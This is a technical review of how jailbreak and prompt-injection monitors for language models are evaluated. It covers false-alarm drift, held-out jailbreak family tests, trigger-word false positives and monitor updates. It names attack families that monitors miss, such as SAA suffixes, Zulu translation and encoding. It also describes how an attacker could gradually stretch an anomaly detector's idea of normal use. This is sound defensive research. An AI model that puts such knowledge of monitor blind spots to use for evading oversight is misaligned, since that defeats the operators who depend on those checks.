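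### Why a random split cannot reveal the problem

Many builders shuffle one dataset, calibrate the monitor on part of it and test on the rest. Shuffling makes the two parts alike, so the test cannot measure how the false alarm rate changes when legitimate use changes.

Statisticians call data exchangeable if every ordering is equally probable. Suppose a builder has calibration scores from 200 legitimate requests and sets the threshold at the tenth highest. If a new legitimate request's score is exchangeable with these, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 10/201, or about 5%. This holds for any monitor, even one that assigns scores at random. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies such a guarantee to language models that classify text, and notes that it does not extend to arbitrary changes in the data.

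Repeated random splits therefore measure only chance variation. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of detector, which looks for hidden marks in a model's output. Over 20 random splits with a 5% target, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.84% and ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%. Chance alone would produce about that much variation in samples of a few hundred items.

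Holding out a whole source of harmless text from training can sharply raise the measured false positive rate. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, one of which consisted of emails from the energy company Enron. When the training data included other Enron emails, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the test emails. When Fomin left out the whole Enron dataset, it wrongly flagged 17.4%. The two tests used different samples of emails, but each contained thousands, so chance cannot explain the gap.

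The probe had probably learned to recognise datasets. Many of the 18 datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so any feature that identified one of them also predicted the label. A classifier trained on the same activations could identify a prompt's dataset 89% of the time. A probe can learn, for example, that text formatted like an Enron email is harmless. Random splits don't expose this error because the test set contains Enron emails too, but the probe fails on another company's email.

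When Fomin held out each harmless dataset in turn, the false positive rate at the same threshold ranged from 0.4% for Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to 17.4% for Enron. Fomin also tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on its sources, and none came close to closing the gap.

Random splits also mix dates. A builder with dated logs can instead calibrate on older months and test on the newest one, but there is little published evidence on how monitors change over time. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) studies how to maintain safety classifiers as traffic changes, but it simulates those changes by adding new prompt categories to recorded traffic and lists drift in live use as untested.

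*HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models on a related task, checking whether academic citations are genuine. Its results suggest that false alarm rates can depend heavily on a paper's date. Several models wrongly flagged at least 59% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, a far higher share than for papers from 2021 to 2023, while two models had similar rates in both periods. The affected models may have treated papers published after their training as invented. A misuse monitor could similarly flag legitimate use of a new programming library.

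### Medical images and Swahili conversations

The evidence against one-class monitors comes from tests with unfamiliar legitimate inputs. Hua and colleagues trained JailDAM on 80% of the MM-Vet questions and tested it on the remaining 20% and a set of attacks. Without retraining the monitor, they then added legitimate medical images with questions about them and legitimate text-only instructions to the test.

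| Legitimate inputs in the test | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions about images | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus medical images and text instructions | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would have fallen somewhat even if the false positive rate had stayed the same, because the larger test contained more legitimate inputs to flag by mistake. AUROC does not depend on the ratio of attacks to legitimate inputs, so its fall is better evidence that the monitor had trouble with the new material.

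JailDAM's average reconstruction error was 0.099 for familiar questions, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for medical questions. By this measure the medical questions were slightly more abnormal than the attacks, so no threshold could catch most attacks and pass most medical questions. The text instructions did not cause this problem, because the monitor reconstructed them easily. An AUROC over several legitimate sources is a weighted average of the AUROCs for each source, so the AUROC for medical questions alone must have been below 0.71.

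MOOD, the benchmark of unforeseen failures, includes a similar test in which the language changes. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of safe conversations in English. The table shows the results for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B. Recall is the average over MOOD's sets of unsafe conversations.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate in Swahili |
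|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With a language model's rating of its own uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Mahalanobis distance raised recall by six points but flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili. Asking a language model how certain it was about each conversation raised recall by less but caused few false alarms, so a monitor can use a signal of unfamiliarity without flagging nearly every harmless conversation in a new language.

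The guard model's 0% is hard to interpret because MOOD contains no set of harmful Swahili conversations, and a guard that understood no Swahili and passed everything would also score 0%. Classifiers can also flag too much. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises the unsafe score, and its training data are designed to remove it. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, so MOOD's test would not detect that shortcut. A builder needs both harmless and harmful examples in each language, and should include several scripts.

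### Repairing a one-class monitor with a few examples

Feng and colleagues reply that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they verify that the conversations are harmless. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance cut the false positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no change in average recall. That is a large improvement for so little work, though the new rate is still more than seven times the 1% target.

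A simplified calculation shows how so few examples can matter. Suppose the monitor has 40,000 normal examples with a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units away in that direction. Adding 20 of them, a share f of about 0.0005, raises the variance from 1 to about

1 + f · 100² = 6,

so the standard deviation becomes about 2.45. The distance of a Swahili conversation then falls from 100 to about 41. The 20 examples are rare, but they are so extreme that they stretch the monitor's idea of normal variation.

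The operator has to notice the problem before making this repair. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are in Swahili, and the monitor flags 1% of the rest. If the Swahili requests add about 980 false alarms to a daily total of about 10,000, the operator could mistake the increase for ordinary variation unless they count alarms by language. Someone who reads Swahili must then check the conversations. For medical images or firmware, the reviewer needs specialist knowledge.

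The repair can also make the monitor miss attacks. The calculation above depends only on where the examples lie, so 20 attack prompts that a reviewer mistook for normal use would stretch the distribution just as much, and later attacks in the same direction would look less unusual. Axelsson warned about intruders who gradually train an anomaly detector. Here, an attacker could send harmless requests in an unusual format, wait for the operator to accept the format as normal, and then use it for harmful requests.

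Even correctly verified examples carry some of this risk, because harmful Swahili conversations may lie in the same direction as harmless ones. The unchanged recall in MOOD doesn't rule this out, since the test included no harmful Swahili conversations. An operator can reduce the risk by taking examples from several unrelated accounts and testing the repaired monitor on harmful requests in the same language or on the same subject. A discriminative classifier running alongside the one-class monitor could still catch some of the harmful conversations that the repaired monitor misses.

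### Monitors that use known attacks drift too

Labelled attacks do not keep a threshold's false positive rate stable when legitimate use changes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues ran five detectors on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, then measured the actual rate on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, both drawn from real chatbot users.

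Their linear probe, trained on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts, is the clearest example of a classifier trained on known attacks. MTK combines the two approaches. It compares each prompt with the same 1,600 examples at several layers of the model, then runs an anomaly detector on the comparisons. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal. The perplexity filter uses no attack examples.

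The table gives the range of false positive rates across the four models. The last two columns show the detection rate on Llama 2, averaged over twelve jailbreak families, with each threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on the named dataset.

| Detector | False positive rate on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
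| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

The detectors were calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate on only 200 prompts, so chance could push the actual rate to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded even that. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the 5% target, and the probe's false alarm rate was between 15.2% and 25.6%.

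Tehabsim and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat gave a lower false positive rate, so the size of the calibration set was not the cause. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed little. But some of the benign examples used to train the probe and MTK came from Dolly. Although the team excluded exact duplicates from calibration, the remaining Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, so calibrating on them set the threshold too low. A builder should therefore calibrate on a source that the monitor did not train on.

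Resetting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the false positive rate close to 5% but lowered detection. The Llama 2 probe's average detection rate fell from 95% to 71%. At the original threshold, its false positive rate on ToxicChat was about 20%, so it had never achieved 95% detection with a 5% false positive rate for those users. With a 1% target, its average detection rate was 36%. Detection varied widely between jailbreak families.

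Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, which favours calibrating on real users' prompts. Neither ToxicChat nor WildChat represents every service, and WildChat's harmless labels were assigned automatically, so some prompts counted as false alarms may actually be harmful.

Other detectors show the same pattern. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector that uses a model's activations to identify jailbreaks and prompt injections. The version for Gemma 3 had to keep false positives at or below 0.1% on validation data, but it flagged 6% of the legitimate text in the test. Most of those false alarms came from two sources, one of which was the public dataset Dolly. Because Dolly was difficult for this detector but easy for those in *Beyond AUROC*, a builder cannot assume that a public dataset is a safe stand-in for normal traffic.

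The contrastive detectors from Hua and colleagues also varied between training runs. With LLaVA, the best nearest-neighbour version averaged a 10.1% false positive rate over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, and the rate in its best run was 1.7%. A builder who trains only once could easily get an unrepresentative result. Kramár and colleagues likewise conclude that changes in the data remain difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers.

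### Harmless prompts that contain trigger words

A discriminative classifier can also learn to flag words common in attacks. For example, it may flag a programmer's question about how to "ignore" a compiler warning because the same word often appears in prompts that tell a model to ignore its instructions. Ordinary test data may contain too few such harmless requests to reveal the problem.

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test set for measuring false alarms triggered by particular words. The researchers compared a collection of prompt injections with ordinary user requests and picked out words that were much more frequent in the attacks. They removed irrelevant words, then had language models write harmless sentences using the remaining ones. The set has 339 prompts, with equal numbers containing one, two and three of these words.

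In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) used NotInject to test three released prompt-injection detectors and a general language model acting as a judge. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts and then kept it fixed. The table shows the false positive rates on three other kinds of harmless text.

| Detector | Prompts with trigger words | Emails and tables | Harmless prompts from a jailbreak dataset |
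|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 46.0% | 39.7% | 1.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 19.2% | 14.5% | 16.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 13.0% | 2.7% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as a judge | 2.9% | 0.1% | 8.8% |

ProtectAI v2 was the worst of the four on trigger words and documents but the best on the harmless prompts in the last column, so a builder who tested only one kind of text could pick the wrong detector. Users of the released detectors would normally see different rates. To reach 1% on ordinary prompts, Biswas had to set the three detectors' thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes them unusually sensitive.

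Recent guard models do better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report that Granite Guardian's false positive rate rose from 1.8% on prompts with one trigger word to 10.6% on prompts with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, and Llama Guard 4's from 0% to 2.7%. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the prompts. There are only 113 prompts for each number of trigger words, so a true rate of about 2.6% could still produce no flags.

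LLaDA-Guard differs from the others in how it computes its score. For a prompt x, it estimates

log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe),

which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the theory of the best possible detector. To get these estimates, the model hides parts of the prompt and measures how well it can reconstruct them under each label. The score therefore depends on the whole prompt, whereas a model trained only to output a verdict can rely on whichever few words separate its training classes. In one example from Lek and colleagues, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdicts of ordinary guard models, and moving it within the prompt could reverse the decision.

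A language model used as a judge may avoid relying on trigger words, but its false positive rate depends on its instructions. Fomin tried four versions of the instructions for a Llama judge, and the rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. When told to act as a security analyst, the judge flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. An operator who rewords a judge's instructions should repeat the whole false alarm check.

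### What a rise from 5% to 20% costs

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its monitor behaves like the Llama 2 probe in *Beyond AUROC*. The builder expects a 5% false positive rate, but the actual rate is 20%. The operator can leave the threshold alone or reset it.

| | Expected | Realised | After resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% | 5% |
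| Attacks flagged | 95 | 95 | 71 |
| False alarms per day | 49,995 | 199,980 | 49,995 |
| Share of flags that are attacks | 1 in 527 | 1 in 2,106 | 1 in 705 |

The actual false alarm rate of 20%, rather than the expected 5%, means about 150,000 extra false alarms a day. At one minute per flag, reviewing every flag would take about 417 people working eight hours a day, instead of about 104. Few operators would review every flag by hand at either rate, but a second model reviewing them would also have four times as much to read.

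Resetting the threshold reduces the number of flagged attacks from 95 to 71, but it can increase the number reviewers reach when they can't read every flag. If they can read about 50,000 flags a day and pick at random from the 200,000, they reach only about 24 of the 95 attacks. After the reset, they can read every flag and reach all 71. Reviewing the 50,000 highest-scoring flags without a reset would have the same effect.

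If the monitor blocks requests automatically, false alarms directly affect users. Someone who sends 20 legitimate requests a day would have a 64% chance of at least one wrongful block per day at a 5% false alarm rate, and almost 99% at a 20% rate. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, errors concentrate on people whose work looks unfamiliar or resembles an attack, so most users might notice nothing while a hospital or a firmware company finds the service unusable.

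## Testing on jailbreak families held out of training

The closest substitute for testing a monitor on attacks that don't exist yet is a held-out family test. The builder hides one known jailbreak family from the monitor during training, then measures how much of that family it catches. Published results range from near-perfect detection to almost none. Real differences between monitors explain some of this range, as do tests that held out less than they appeared to.

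### How to run the test

1. **Define families by technique.** Encoding a request is one family and role-play is another. New kinds of harm need a separate test with their own labels.
2. **Remove one family entirely.** Its prompts must not appear in the training data, in any reference set that the monitor compares prompts with, or in the data for choosing settings.
3. **Remove near-duplicates and shared templates.** A prompt that reuses the wording of a training example is hardly new.
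4. **Fix a low false positive rate.** The threshold should come from real users' legitimate prompts, as in the false alarm check.
5. **Report recall for each family, with the number of prompts.** One family in *Beyond AUROC* has only 19 prompts, so a single prompt changes its recall by five points.
6. **Repeat** for every family and for several random choices of training examples.

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, shows how much a classifier's accuracy can depend on how the data is split between training and testing. Akhi trained DeBERTa, a fairly small text model, to separate prompt injections from harmless instructions, using synthetic prompts built from templates. On a random split, the classifier got every test prompt right. But 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, and the training data covered every type of attack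 in the test. Akhi then withheld three attack types from training: encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, while labelling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0%.

### Withholding a family and withholding a dataset

A builder can also withhold a whole dataset, as Fomin did with the Enron emails. This shows how much the monitor relied on the formatting and subject matter of one source, but other datasets may still contain the same technique. Withholding a jailbreak family removes its technique from every dataset, though the attacks left in training may come from the same source as the withheld ones and share their style.

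For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin measured an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Results on the same dataset could also differ greatly between models. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in software tools' output, while a probe on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

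Fomin also held out whole categories of data. The table shows the Llama probe's accuracy, which equals recall on sets that contain only attacks.

| Category | One dataset withheld | Whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections hidden in other content | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The first category contains two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, which lie close together in the model's activations. Training on one helped the probe with the other, so the test became much harder when both were left out of training. The jailbreak and injection datasets apparently helped each other very little. For one set of email injections, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were also left out.

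These categories are broader than jailbreak families, but the same problem can arise with families. If two families are closely related and only one is withheld from training, the test overstates how well the monitor detects new kinds of attack. A thorough builder would run both kinds of test and also try withholding related families together.

**Dataset shortcuts.** To find out what the probe had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any prompt. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept. Fomin trained a classifier on these features, retrained it without each dataset in turn, and computed for each feature j

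rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the feature's weight in the full classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i. If a weight of 2.0 falls to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, r is 0.03, and the feature was useful almost entirely because of that dataset. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if r was 0.5 or less. By this standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B, and 44% were on Gemma 3 27B.

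On Llama, the share ranges from 14% to 56% as the cutoff varies between 0.3 and 0.7. Removing the 14 shortcuts Fomin identified on Llama changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the whole gap, and deleting suspicious features is unlikely to replace a held-out test.

### Why the results disagree

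Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) obtained the most encouraging results in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They trained BERT, an older text model, mostly on jailbreaks people had shared online, withholding one of five jailbreak types from training at a time. Recall on the withheld type was 100% for two types, 96% for two others, and 92% for ethical appeals, which give the target model a moral argument for breaking its rules.

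Several features of this test made it easier than it looks. Three of the five types are forms of what Hawkins and colleagues call privilege escalation, such as telling the model that it is a superior version of itself. When they withheld one of these types, the other two stayed in training. Ethical appeals, which they describe as the most distinct type, had no closely related type in training. Most of the type labels also came from a classifier that was right a little over 80% of the time, so some prompts of the withheld type may have remained in the training data. The dataset left out attacks in other languages and unreadable strings, and the test did not hold the false positive rate at a fixed low level.

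The jailbreaks also shared vocabulary. Many mentioned OpenAI or ethics, regardless of technique, so a classifier could recognise a new type partly by these words.

Akhi's withheld types were more varied. The classifier caught 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the encoded ones, probably because a split instruction still contains readable fragments of the attack, while encoded text often contains none. Encoded prompts made up about nine in ten of the misses, so the overall accuracy of 75.5% depends heavily on how many encoded prompts the test contained. Training on a quarter of the data gave an accuracy of 76.2%, so more data of the familiar types did not help. On 60 injections written by hand, the classifier caught only 22.2%.

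In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten released guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that some models had trained on the public prompts, although the experiment cannot show this.

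Many of the new prompts were also harder because they used a business or research setting to hide their purpose. In one, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to the company's supplier database. A guard that sees only this message may reasonably classify it as harmless, so whether some of the "misses" are really misses depends on how one labels such requests. Young wrote the prompts to get past guards, so they are a useful stress test, but results on them are a poor estimate of average performance on new attacks.

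Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but this is weak evidence of robustness. Young's totals imply that it caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, and it wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. A guard that flagged prompts at random would show no drop in recall. Drops can be meaningfully compared only between monitors that have similar recall on familiar attacks at the same false positive rate.

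### High AUROC with almost no recall

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, introduced MTK, which uses no jailbreaks in training, so every family is new to it. Its reference set has 800 benign prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones. At each layer of the protected model, MTK ranks all 1,600 by distance from the incoming prompt and averages the ranks of the k nearest benign ones. If mⱼ harmful prompts lie closer than the j-th nearest benign prompt, the average rank is

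r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ.

Zhang and colleagues set k to 10, so r is 5.5 when no harmful prompts are nearby and 11.5 when six harmful prompts lie closer than all ten benign ones. They expect a benign prompt to stay near other benign prompts through all the layers, and a jailbreak to start near harmful requests and later move towards benign ones.

An isolation forest takes the list of ranks across layers, repeatedly splits the data at random, and treats points that separate from the rest after few splits as anomalies. Zhang and colleagues fitted the forest only to benign prompts, so MTK is a one-class model. However, the harmful prompts in its reference set shape the representation it uses.

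Over ten jailbreak families and four models, MTK's AUROC averaged 0.940. Against one family on Llama 2, it caught 95% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim and colleagues tested the released version of MTK on twelve families and found average AUROCs between 0.912 and 0.962. But when they set the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on real users' prompts, average recall was between 55% and 74%. The table shows five of the families on two models.

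| Family | Technique | Llama 3: AUROC | Llama 3: recall | Mistral: AUROC | Mistral: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | Adds a fixed template and a string of characters found by search | 0.918 | 0.2% | 0.981 | 100% |
| Zulu | Translates the request | 0.975 | 75.2% | 0.958 | 68.8% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a jailbreak template automatically | 0.984 | 95.6% | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| DrAttack | Breaks the request into parts | 0.960 | 86.2% | 0.928 | 12.4% |
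| PAIR | Has another language model refine the prompt | 0.956 | 82.8% | 0.977 | 90.6% |

Recall can be near zero despite a high AUROC if enough legitimate prompts score above the attacks, as in the earlier example of an unusable monitor. On Llama 2, recall on SAA rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A builder should therefore report recall at several thresholds near the intended one.

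The released SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, so they amount to little more than one test case. Tehabsim and colleagues made 850 new ones, each with a different request, and MTK on Llama 3 caught 0.7% of them. When they removed the string of characters at the end of each prompt, MTK caught 96.9%, so the string had evidently hidden requests that MTK could otherwise detect.

The problem extended beyond SAA and MTK. *Beyond AUROC* covers four detectors that read a model's internal signals, each on four models. In 11 of these 16 combinations, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but recall below 20%. Excluding SAA, this happened in 9 combinations, and in 8 of those the family was Zulu. At a 1% false positive rate, the best combination, the linear probe on Llama 3, averaged 41.6% recall over the twelve families.

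### Adding one family to the reference set

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested what happens when MTK's reference set includes examples of a family it misses. They replaced 200 of the 800 harmful prompts with SAA-style prompts, refitted the forest and reset the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. None of the added prompts appeared in the test. Each figure below is an average over three reference sets.

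| Model | SAA recall, before | SAA recall, after | Other eleven families, before | Other eleven families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

As a control, the team replaced the same 200 prompts with other plain harmful requests. Recall on SAA stayed below 1% on the first three models, so the improvement came from the SAA-style prompts rather than from the replacement.

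MTK's formula helps explain the improvement. On Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts originally had fewer harmful prompts among their near neighbours than legitimate prompts did, so by this measure they looked more harmless than legitimate prompts. The new reference prompts added harmful examples close to them. On Mistral, SAA prompts originally had more harmful near neighbours than legitimate prompts did, and adding the examples did not help.

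The loss on other families matters at least as much. On Mistral, average recall on the other eleven families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, while the control lowered it only to 41.7%. A wider spread of scores on legitimate inputs may have raised the threshold, as with the retrained detectors discussed earlier.

With the test prompts and the forest held fixed, SAA recall on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random reference set. This is why the experiment started from 43.8% on Mistral even though the released version of MTK caught every SAA prompt there. The random seed in the released code ranked first of 50 seeds by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth, so a builder would probably get somewhat worse results from a fresh reference set.

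### Updating a monitor after a new family appears

Attackers who adapt to a monitor succeed more often than these static tests show, so a company also needs to know how quickly its monitor can learn a new jailbreak family from the first few examples.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for this in *Rapid Response*. After someone finds a jailbreak, a language model summarises the strategy and writes about a thousand variants that ask for other harmful things. The company then trains its guard model on the variants and legitimate prompts, and resets the threshold to keep the refusal rate where it was.

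Peng and colleagues tried this on six strategies, with one observed example of each. Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks with the same strategies, and more than 15 on altered versions. In one altered version, the attacker switched from a Caesar cipher to Morse code. Producing more variants helped much more than using a better model to write them.

The altered versions still belong to families that the guard had seen, so this experiment measures how well the guard adapts after an attack is discovered, not whether it detects new families. Refusals of legitimate requests rose only slightly, but the guard had trained on legitimate prompts from WildChat, which also supplied the test prompts. The method also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack.

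Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that step in *AdaptiveGuard*. Their system trains a small classifier on safe and unsafe prompts and measures the Mahalanobis distance from each new prompt to the nearer of the two classes. If the distance is too large, the system treats the prompt as unfamiliar and updates the classifier on it. In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types, the distance check flagged 95.5% of them as unfamiliar. The classifier then needed a median of two updates to reach its best recall on a type, though it took longer for Base64 encoding and translation into Zulu.

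The training data for the distance check included 17,176 other jailbreaks, so the ten types were less new than this suggests. Yang and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of familiar training prompts exceeded it, but the reported precision of 96.8% implies a false positive rate of about 3.5% on familiar test prompts (33 of 954). Every prompt in the updates was a real attack, so the experiment did not test what happens when a legitimate customer triggers an update.

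Results from Akhi's classifier suggest that such an update could go badly. Akhi added 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data, and accuracy on a test of these attack types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The improvement held for attacks built from templates that the 24 examples did not use. Akhi then tested the classifier on encodings and ways of splitting text that appeared nowhere in the dataset, using 50 malicious and 50 harmless prompts of each kind.

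| Prompts | Correct before | Correct after 24 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, encoded | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Harmless, encoded | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Malicious, split into pieces | 96.0% | 100% |
| Harmless, split into pieces | 76.7% | 35.3% |

The classifier had learned to treat encoding as a sign of attack because its training data contained no harmless encoded prompts. A recall test alone would have made the update look like a complete success. When builders add examples of a new technique, they should also add harmless requests that use it, then measure false alarms on other harmless requests that use it.

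More recent systems repeat this process continuously. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model in production and a second system that monitors its traffic for new jailbreak techniques and for harmful subjects the guard doesn't cover. When the second system confirms a gap, it produces an updated guard. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) also searches periodically for new jailbreak datasets and papers, and turns each paper into a short description of the attack. This could prepare a company for a published attack before anyone uses it against the service, but an attacker who keeps a technique secret would still have the advantage.

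### How the predictions held up

In theory, a one-class model should catch families that look unusual, a classifier should catch those that resemble known attacks, and all approaches should miss those that look ordinary. *Beyond AUROC* ran different kinds of detector on the same attacks, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The ranges below cover the four models at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Examples it uses | Average recall over twelve families | Recall on SAA |
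|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | No attacks | 8.5–17.1% | 25.2–100% |
| MTK | Benign prompts, with plain harmful requests for comparison | 12.5–36.9% | 0–0.4% |
| Linear probe | Benign prompts and plain harmful requests | 18.8–41.6% | 0% |

The perplexity filter fits the prediction for one-class models well. It caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models but missed most of the fluent families. The probe, also as expected, had the highest average recall on three of the four models but missed every prompt in a family that looked nothing like its training examples. Running both would cover more families than running either alone, but would also raise some extra false alarms.

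SAA prompts look bizarre to a human reader, but not in the representation that MTK uses. LoD's recall also varied widely between families.

Results from Hawkins and colleagues and the split instructions in Akhi's test suggest that resemblance to known attacks helped classifiers, but it was not always enough. Fomin's probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench even when its training data included the closely related AdvBench. MOOD's guard model, trained on plainly worded harm, caught 46% of jailbreaks.

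Fomin also compared the probe with a method that only measures Mahalanobis distance to the average malicious and average benign prompt. When a whole dataset was withheld from training, the probe's accuracy was 81.8% and the distance method's was 76.0%. The probe did much better on instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, scoring 63.1% to the distance method's 32.0%. But the distance method raised fewer false alarms on all five harmless datasets, so part of the probe's advantage may come from a threshold that flags more prompts.

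The evidence on jailbreak families that look like ordinary traffic is thinner but agrees with the prediction. The guard models in Young's test let through 87% of the attacks with a business setting, and contrastive scoring missed most gradual multi-turn attacks until it had examples of them. Neither test included a purely one-class monitor.

**Open-set recognition** had mixed results. The high detection rate in *AdaptiveGuard* fits the prediction for unusual families, since many of its attacks used ciphers or other strange formats. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* ran a harder test, withholding each of eleven attack methods in turn. For every known source, its detector computes p, roughly the share of that source's examples that are at least as far from the source's centre as the new prompt is. It then averages −log p over the last ten prompts. The value of −log p is 0.69 for a typical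 prompt with p = 0.5 and 4.6 for one with p = 0.01. The detector raises an alarm only if the average is high for every known source three times in a row.

This version detected 45.8% of switches to an unseen source, and another, which accumulates evidence over the stream's whole history, detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams of attacks from a single known source. Across the eleven methods, detection correlated at 0.98 with distance from the nearest known source. A strong correlation is unsurprising because the distance measure uses the same p-values as the detector, but it confirms that the detector can miss a new source that lies close to a known one. An ordinary classifier may still catch such an attack, so missing it is less serious than missing an attack that looks like normal use.

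Adding these detectors to the existing monitor MTK raised the share of otherwise successful attacks that the system intercepted from 39.7% to 47.1–49.7%. Adding them to Prompt Guard 2, another existing monitor, raised it from 30.4% to 37.4–40.0%. Every 100 additional interventions stopped between five and eight such attacks. The streams contained only attack prompts, so an operator would still have to measure how often a new customer triggers the detectors.
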